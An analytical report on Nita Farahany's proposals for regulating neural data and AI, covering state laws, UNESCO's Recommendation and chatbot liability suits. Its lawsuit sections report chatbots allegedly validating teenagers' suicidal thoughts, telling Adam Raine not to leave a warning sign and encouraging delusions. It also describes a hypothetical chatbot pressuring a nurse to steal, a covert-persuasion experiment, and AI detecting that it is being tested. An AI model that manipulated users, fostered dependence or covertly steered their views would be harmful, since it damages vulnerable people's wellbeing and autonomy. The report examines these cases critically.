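Colorado passed the first US state law on neural data in April 2024, and California followed that September. Pluribus News reported that Montana and Connecticut passed theirs in 2025 and Vermont in 2026, and that a Delaware bill had passed the legislature but still needed the governor's signature. The laws have had support from both parties. *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), testimony to Vermont's legislature, gives the votes in Colorado as 61–1 and 34–0.

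The first four laws define the data differently:

| State | Where the data comes from | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Central or peripheral nervous system | May apply only to data used for identification |
| California | Central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes information inferred from non-neural sources |
| Montana | Central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation |
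| Connecticut | Central nervous system only | Leaves out the peripheral nerves |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves in the rest of the body. The difference matters for Meta's wristband, which records electrical activity in the muscles. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste think such signals should count as neural data. The Colorado and California definitions may be wide enough to include them, but Connecticut's is not. Montana's list of excluded effects also contains "motor activity", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (2025), so the wristband may fall outside that law too.

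Commentators disagree about whether Colorado's law protects neural data that is not used for identification. The law protects "biological data" used for identification and lists neural data as one kind of biological data. Fortune (2024) concluded that brain data receives protection only when a company collects it to identify someone. Magee and colleagues read that limit as applying only to the other kinds of biological data. If Fortune is right, the law does not cover an employer who uses EEG to see whether staff are bored.

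Yaeger (2026) warns that courts could also find that state laws conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech or that federal law overrides them. Yaeger suggests that effective protection may need federal regulation, industry standards and international cooperation.

### Work towards a uniform US law

Farahany has had a more direct role at the Uniform Law Commission, a non-profit body of lawyers that writes model laws for the states. Every state has adopted at least part of its best-known work, the Uniform Commercial Code. In April 2024 the commission approved a study committee on "Mental Privacy, Cognitive Biometrics, and Neural Data" (Uniform Law Commission, *ULC 2024 Annual Meeting Highlights*, 2024). Farahany chaired the committee, whose name includes her wider category, cognitive biometrics.

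A study committee at the Uniform Law Commission recommends whether the commission should draft a law, and a separate drafting committee then writes it. The commission's *Study Committees* still listed mental privacy in April 2026, two years after the committee was approved, so the project had not reached the drafting stage. Even a finished model law might not be widely adopted. More than a year after the commission completed an earlier model act on data privacy, only three states had introduced it in their legislatures.

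Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act on 24 September 2025. According to Covington's *Congress Introduces Neural Data Bill* (2025), it would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study how existing law governs neural data and where more regulation is needed. The White House science office would also issue guidance on federal agencies' use of neurotechnology. The bill would not give anyone new rights over their data.

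The senators sponsoring the MIND Act want the FTC to examine harms including manipulation, discrimination, neuromarketing and the sale of neural data, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *The MIND Act* (2025). Farahany similarly proposes finding out how companies' products affect people before deciding where influence becomes a violation. *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace*, a paper on brain monitoring at work, still describes federal legislation as proposed. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

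### The UNESCO Recommendation

Farahany's clearest influence is on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, adopted by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. She and the French neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss led the expert group that drafted it, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. Ienca was also a member. The group's first draft used the term "cognitive biometric data". Magee and colleagues cite that draft in support of their proposal, but it is not independent support because, as they disclose, two of the three helped write it.

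Member states received the draft in September 2024 and had until the end of the year to comment, according to a timeline from Feinholz (2026), a UNESCO official. Experts from 80 countries negotiated the text in May 2025.

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, on 11 November 2025, the date given in a guide to the text by the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO. UN News (2025) reported that delegates had adopted it "on Wednesday", apparently 5 November, which may be the date of an earlier vote at the same conference. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* gives 12 November, but Smedley (2025) identifies that as the day it entered into force.

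The Recommendation goes further than the neural data laws. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) explains that paragraph 17 applies the same ethical principles to neural, "indirect neural" and non-neural data that allows inferences about mental states. The national commissions' guide gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples. Under paragraphs 85 and 86, states should consider treating all such data as sensitive. These paragraphs also address companies that require people to share it in order to use a product. In the gaming example, the same principles would therefore apply to the headband and the watch.

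**Workers.** According to the guide, employers should use neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Each worker must opt in and be able to opt out at any time. States should stop employers from collecting the data outside working hours or using it for purposes the workers have not agreed to. These rules are stricter than Farahany's own position. She accepts fatigue monitoring for lorry drivers, but under paragraph 124 a driver could refuse to wear the device.

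States should allow neurotechnology to be used on children for medical purposes and for other scientifically proven purposes that serve the child's best interests, such as helping a pupil with learning difficulties, but not to improve the performance of healthy children. Schools need an oversight mechanism, and children should be free to refuse without pressure from the school or their classmates. The attention headsets that Farahany described in a Chinese classroom would be very hard to justify under these rules.

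Under the Recommendation, states should also ban the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems and the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep, according to Inside Privacy.

None of this is binding, so a worker cannot sue an employer for breaching the Recommendation. Horiuchi notes that it does not specify who must carry out each duty or what remedy a victim would have. It may still influence later law. Inside Privacy suggests that regulators could cite it when they enforce existing privacy laws, and says that UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

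### Regulating the inference

The AI Act already contains a binding rule of the kind Farahany wants. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An EU employer that used earbuds to detect a worker's joy at a 2% raise would probably be breaking the law, even if the worker had consented. The ban is limited to emotions, so it may not cover a system that measures only attention. According to Horiuchi, the European Commission's guidelines also exclude systems that infer emotions from written text.

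Extending such rules to every mental state could make them too broad. A shopping history or a playlist can support some guess about a person's mood, so a category based on possible inferences might include almost all personal data. Magee and colleagues reply that laws on biometric identification face similar uncertainty and that regulators can issue guidance on borderline cases. Their definition is also limited to neural data and data from biometric sensors and biosensors.

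That limit keeps the category manageable, but it seems to exclude what people type to a chatbot, even though Farahany considers this revealing. Her definition therefore has a fault similar to the one she finds in neural data laws, because it protects an inference drawn from someone's pulse but not the same inference drawn from their messages.

Horiuchi, a researcher at Rikkyo University in Tokyo, proposes rules that apply to an inference whatever its source. For example, an employer might reject a job applicant because a score labels them emotionally unstable, whether the score came from a brain sensor or from the applicant's old social media posts. In an experiment Horiuchi cites, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The average correlation with the people's own answers to a personality questionnaire was only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect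 match. An employer could still rely on such a weak estimate, so the rules would apply whether or not the inference is accurate.

The rules would take effect when three conditions hold:

1. A technology produces, or someone sets it up to produce, a score, label or other output.
2. Someone presents or uses the output as evidence of what a person thinks, feels or intends, or of a similar mental characteristic.
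3. The output can be linked to an identifiable person.

The rules would cover a heart-rate reading only once a program turned it into an anxiety score, and a spelling assistant only if it used a person's writing to build a profile of, say, depression.

The duties then depend on the use and the risk. A mood tracker that keeps its results on the user's phone would need little more than a clear explanation and a way to delete them. The employer's score would fall in the highest of three tiers, so the employer would have to validate it for hiring, tell the applicant how it affected the decision, and have a person review it who has the authority to disregard it. Brain implants would carry extra safety duties, which partly addresses Yuste's concern that neural technology is special. Some practices would be banned by default, such as secretly profiling applicants' religion or politics to exclude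 them.

This deals with the breadth objection better than a new category of data does, because most data stays outside the rules until someone uses it to make a claim about a person's mind. But it is complex. A regulator would have to work through seven questions to classify each practice, and Horiuchi acknowledges that nobody has tested the thresholds between the tiers.

The proposal also leaves stored brain recordings unprotected, which Farahany's definition does not. If a company kept raw EEG recordings to decode later, Horiuchi's rules would apply only once it set out to make an inference from them. Magee and colleagues would protect the recordings from the start because someone could decode them. A good law would probably need to do both, protecting brain recordings as soon as a company collects them and regulating inferences from any source.

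## How does Farahany think AI systems should be regulated?

Neural data laws limit what a company can learn about a person's mind. Farahany also wants to limit how a company's products affect the mind, including products without sensors.

### One problem in three technologies

In a 2023 interview with the online magazine proto.life, Farahany argued against separate rules for neurotechnology, social media and generative AI. She sees the same threats to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination in all three. A headset maker can profit from brain data that employers or governments want. A video app chooses each clip for the individual viewer, who keeps watching without having to pick anything. A chatbot that looks and sounds human exploits people's mental shortcuts and may lead them to believe false information. Farahany also thinks technology moves too quickly for lawmakers to regulate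 one type of product at a time.

Farahany wants consumer-protection agencies such as the FTC to apply cognitive liberty once it is part of national law. She told proto.life that mental manipulation of users should count as an unfair trade practice. This would extend the current statute, under which a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and the injury is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. But she added that the FTC should pursue practices designed to "induce compulsion and cause harm", a standard much closer to existing law.

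Farahany also wants incentives for companies to compete on their users' wellbeing instead of their attention, products designed with that aim, and controls that users can adjust themselves. Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology who took part in the same interview, stressed that competition strongly pushes ordinary companies the other way and that they will exploit whatever the law leaves unprotected. If he is right, redesigning products is unlikely to achieve much without legal pressure.

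Farahany's proposals require a way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence, which she admits is hard. Facebook once altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to change their moods, and she accepts that this was legal. Her test of compulsion and harm works fairly well for an app that keeps a teenager awake all night, but less well for a chatbot that gently steers a user towards one brand of shoes. She wants to see company data before drawing the line. That data could show how much a feature changes behaviour, but not whether the change is wrong, since a good anti-smoking advertisement also changes behaviour.

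### Who is liable for a chatbot?

Farahany discussed liability with Preet Bharara, a former federal prosecutor, in *AI on Trial*, a 2024 podcast series from the legal-news outlet CAFE, using an invented case set in 2028. Lucy, a nurse, is in love with a chatbot called Ryan. Its developers gave it the goal of helping the sick but set no limits on how. Ryan pressures Lucy into stealing hospital medicines for people in poverty, and one of the recipients takes the wrong drug and dies.

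Farahany played with the idea of putting Ryan on trial, since the law already treats corporations as persons. Her actual position was more conventional: a non-human is generally not a defendant, but the company behind it can be. She described two ways to hold the company responsible:

- Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. The argument for this is that developers know most about their systems and are best placed to make them safe.
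- Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. It might have skipped red-teaming, for example, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This leaves more room for innovation and gradually establishes what careful developers are expected to do.

She did not choose between them, but she said that Ryan's developers should bear some liability and that their product could perhaps come off the market until they proved it safe.

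She was firmer about manipulation, and said companies should have a duty to look for it, reduce it and warn users when it emerges. She welcomed labels that tell people they are talking to a chatbot, and watermarks on AI-generated images, but thought companies "need to go further still" by testing how a feature such as Ryan's seductive voice changes what a user feels and does.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

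Within two years Farahany was writing about real cases. Her essay "Cognitive Capture", which CAFE published after California enacted its AI law SB 53 in September 2025, discusses at least three families who sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer III, a teenager in Florida, asked a character what it would say if he could come home right now. It answered "Please do", and seconds later he killed himself. Juliana Peralta, thirteen, died in Colorado after months of conversations in which, her family's lawsuit alleges, characters appeared to validate her suicidal thoughts. A New York teenager known as "Nina" survived a suicide attempt after her mother blocked the app.

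Farahany argues that these children saw harmful content and that the product's design also damaged their ability to think for themselves. She points to characters that mirror a user's emotions, vary the timing of their replies and write with emojis and typos, and says these choices "seem tailored" to exploit known weaknesses. She also criticises companies' red-teaming, which she says does not test whether months of conversation weaken a user's sense of reality.

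California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risk. By Farahany's summary, the law applies only when a single incident kills at least 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage. (The statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths.) She objects that it ignores cumulative damage, such as a thousand teenagers harmed separately over several months. SB 53 has been in force with that limit since January 2026. Another California law, SB 243, took effect the same month and addresses part of the gap. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

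The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harms including emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior". Farahany objects that these harms are symptoms, and that the underlying injury is damage to the capacity to think. She also notes that the bill requires developers to take "reasonable care" but does not define this for a system built to simulate a human relationship.

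Farahany's first objection is weaker than it looks, because a court can hear evidence about distress or changed behaviour much more easily than evidence about an eroded capacity for thought. The vagueness is not unusual either, since negligence law generally leaves courts to decide what care was reasonable. Ramakrishnan, in an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of using negligence law for advanced AI, partly because it is so flexible. But he presents tort law mainly as a way to govern serious risks of physical injury. Courts have less experience with what a careful designer of an artificial companion would do, so Farahany's question still needs an answer.

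Like the MIND Act, the AI LEAD Act will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a different federal bill could override some state child-safety bills without an adequate federal replacement.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

Character.AI's makers argued in the Setzer case that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output. They also invoked Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, and blamed the boy's death on his existing mental health problems and his access to a gun.

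Two outside briefs supported the free-speech defence, and Farahany calls their arguments compelling. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argued that a chatbot's answers result from human editorial choices in training and design. The Supreme Court has protected such choices and has extended protection to new media such as video games. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer emphasized the user's right to receive information and to use tools to create it.

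Farahany replies that the First Amendment presupposes a mind able to receive, evaluate and respond to information. She cites *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court recognised a right to receive information that satisfies a person's "intellectual and emotional needs". She asks whether a teenager who can no longer tell a chatbot from a person is really exercising that right. She distinguishes this confusion from persuasion, which changes what people believe but leaves them able to check it against reality.

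One of Farahany's own examples counts against this appealing idea. Nina wrote in her note that "those ai bots made me feel loved", so she was attached to them even though she knew they were bots. The same could be true of many users. If so, the harm is dependence rather than a failure to recognise a machine, and a reminder every three hours may do little to prevent it. *Stanley* is also an awkward precedent. The court stopped the state from punishing a man for the films he kept at home, whereas Farahany's argument would have judges ask whether a listener's mind is sound enough for the right to apply.

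She sees this danger herself. People increasingly write, translate and create with AI, so an exception for harmful conversations would let governments decide which conversations deserve protection. She warns that authoritarian states would use the precedent against dissidents. But absolute protection would leave people defenceless against systems designed to weaken their autonomy. She calls the tension unsolved and proposes measures that produce knowledge without restricting speech:

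- Companies would have to study cognitive effects before releasing relationship-simulating AI to minors.
- They would have to disclose the psychological techniques in their designs.
- Long-term research on developing minds would get more funding.

This programme is more cautious than taking a product off the market until its maker proves it safe, but it could still conflict with the First Amendment. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content, because the state was probably compelling speech. A narrower duty to report measured effects might survive. A study lasting a few weeks could also miss a dependence that takes months to develop, so the monitoring after release that Farahany suggested in 2024 would be needed as well.

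Other writers see the free-speech problem as smaller or larger than Farahany does. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Zahra Takhshid argues that product liability should govern language models and that the First Amendment should not protect their outputs. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* takes the opposite view, relying on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which readers fell ill after trusting a book about wild mushrooms. The court held that a physical book is a product but the ideas in it are not.

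A chatbot differs from the mushroom book because it responds to the person using it. In Noema's *When The AI Says To Kill*, the lawyer Jay Edelson compares ChatGPT's treatment of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself, to coercion. Raine had written that he wanted to leave a sign so that his parents might see it and stop him, and ChatGPT told him not to leave one. Courts already distinguish coercion from information, and they could do so here without deciding whether Raine had lost the capacity for free thought.

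### The cases since the essay

Farahany wrote that the court in the Setzer case could not avoid the constitutional questions. In an early order, the judge had let the product-liability claim proceed without deciding whether the chatbot's output was speech. But in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle with Setzer's mother and several other families, so the court will probably never resolve those questions.

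The dispute now involves OpenAI. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes suits against the company by Raine's parents and by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who also killed himself. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general had sued the company, following Florida in June. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, an injury close to the one Farahany describes. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

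A social media case suggests how plaintiffs might succeed. In March a jury found Meta negligent for making its platforms' features addictive to children and teenagers, Northeastern Global News reports. The jury judged the product's design, as Farahany wants courts to do. But experts quoted in the report thought causation might be harder to prove against OpenAI, and that a jury's sympathy for children would not carry over to every case.

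### What the persuasion experiments measured

Farahany told Bharara that she worries about companies "softly and subtly hacking" people's brains. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this is easy. In the study of 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

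Open persuasion by AI can be very effective. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

A policy of disclosing attempts to persuade people may not protect them much, because the large effect in these results came from a chatbot that argued openly. The First Amendment also gives open argument its strongest protection.

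Neither experiment measured emotional dependence or whether people had trouble telling what was real. Being persuaded about an economic policy is very different from spending months in a romance with a chatbot. To test Farahany's claim about Character.AI, researchers would need to follow users of companion chatbots over time and measure whether they withdraw from friends, struggle to stop, or become confused about what they are talking to. Her call for such studies is well founded, but in the essay she treats the answer as largely known.

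### The AI law course

Farahany has published much of her autumn 2025 course on AI law and policy on Substack, according to TaxProf Blog's *Farahany*. The course covers a wider range of regulation than her writing on cognitive liberty. Farahany (2025) lists classes on liability, taught through a case of bromide poisoning, and on red-teaming, including what happens when an AI detects that it is being tested.

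**Open models.** *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models* (2025) is about whether the US should restrict models with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Students were assigned to argue for restriction, monitoring or openness, and Farahany points out a serious flaw in each position in her own comments. Restriction is hard to enforce once copies spread, and foreign developers can improve on what they download. Monitoring might detect a biological weapon only after people had died. People have already used open models to make child sexual abuse material.

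Farahany suggested that governments might do better to control training data, computing power or the uses of a model, but she did not recommend a particular law.

**Computing power.** Nine days later, in *Why China Quit US Chips* (2025), she doubted one of those alternatives. The US had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model in January 2025. Farahany concluded that export controls "may well backfire", depending on their objective, because the shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to become more efficient. Its model uses only a few of its many specialised parts for each piece of text.

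The example supports a weaker conclusion. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with an earlier version of the US rules, so it did have advanced hardware. The $6 million cost that Farahany cites covered only the final training run, not the earlier research. The best open models in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the leading American systems. That would also fit the view that export controls slow a competitor without stopping it.

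**Transparency.** Farahany's clearest recommendation comes in *The Glass Box Paradox* (2025). She asks what a person refused a loan could do with the information they receive, and describes five levels:

1. The lender tells the applicant that it used AI.
2. It gives a rough explanation, such as "financial factors".
3. The applicant can test changes, such as a higher income or a co-signer.
4. The applicant can dispute the decision with evidence, and a human can overrule it.
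5. A successful dispute leads the lender to correct the system for everybody.

Farahany says real transparency requires at least the fourth level. Anything less risks becoming "transparency theater", in which an organisation publishes documents that help nobody. This standard is useful because it does not depend on understanding the whole model. For example, an applicant whom the system wrongly recorded as unemployed can correct the error with tax forms.

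Her claim that AI decisions may be impossible to explain is less convincing. Her main evidence is that Anthropic had mapped only about 1% of the features inside its Claude model, and she infers from this that a hiring or insurance system is 99% unknowable. But those systems may be much simpler than Claude, and US lenders must by law give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever software they use. Her caution is better supported for the largest models. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult.

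Farahany also cites a hiring audit published under a New York City law. The employer's AI selected 8.2% of white applicants, 6.5% of Hispanic applicants and 6.4% of Black applicants. She takes the legal limit to be 80% of the highest group's rate and says the system discriminates as much as the law allows. But 80% of 8.2% is 6.56%, so both of the lower rates fall below that limit. The audit therefore supports her point more strongly than she realises. An employer can publish evidence of possible discrimination, and a rejected applicant may still have no way to use it under the audit law.

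### Catastrophic risk and the next book

Farahany's remarks on catastrophic AI risk are brief and mostly conditional. In 2024 she told Bharara that AI systems might develop intentions of their own sooner than people expect, though she did not think any had yet. If they did, she said, there would be "much greater existential risk". In discussing open models, she treats engineered weapons as a serious possibility, but she gives no probability of disaster, and her proposals mainly address harm to individual users.

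Farahany's next book, *Cognitive Extinction*, is due on 16 March 2027 and has a similar focus despite its title. The publisher says digital life is eroding people's ability to think freely, engage with others and be present in their own lives, which threatens institutions and the common ground beneath them. The publisher describes cognitive liberty as "the ability to trust our perceptions and govern ourselves", whereas *The Battle for Your Brain* describes it as a right. People can lose an ability through their own habits even if nobody has violated their rights, and the publisher says rebuilding it "begins with each of us".
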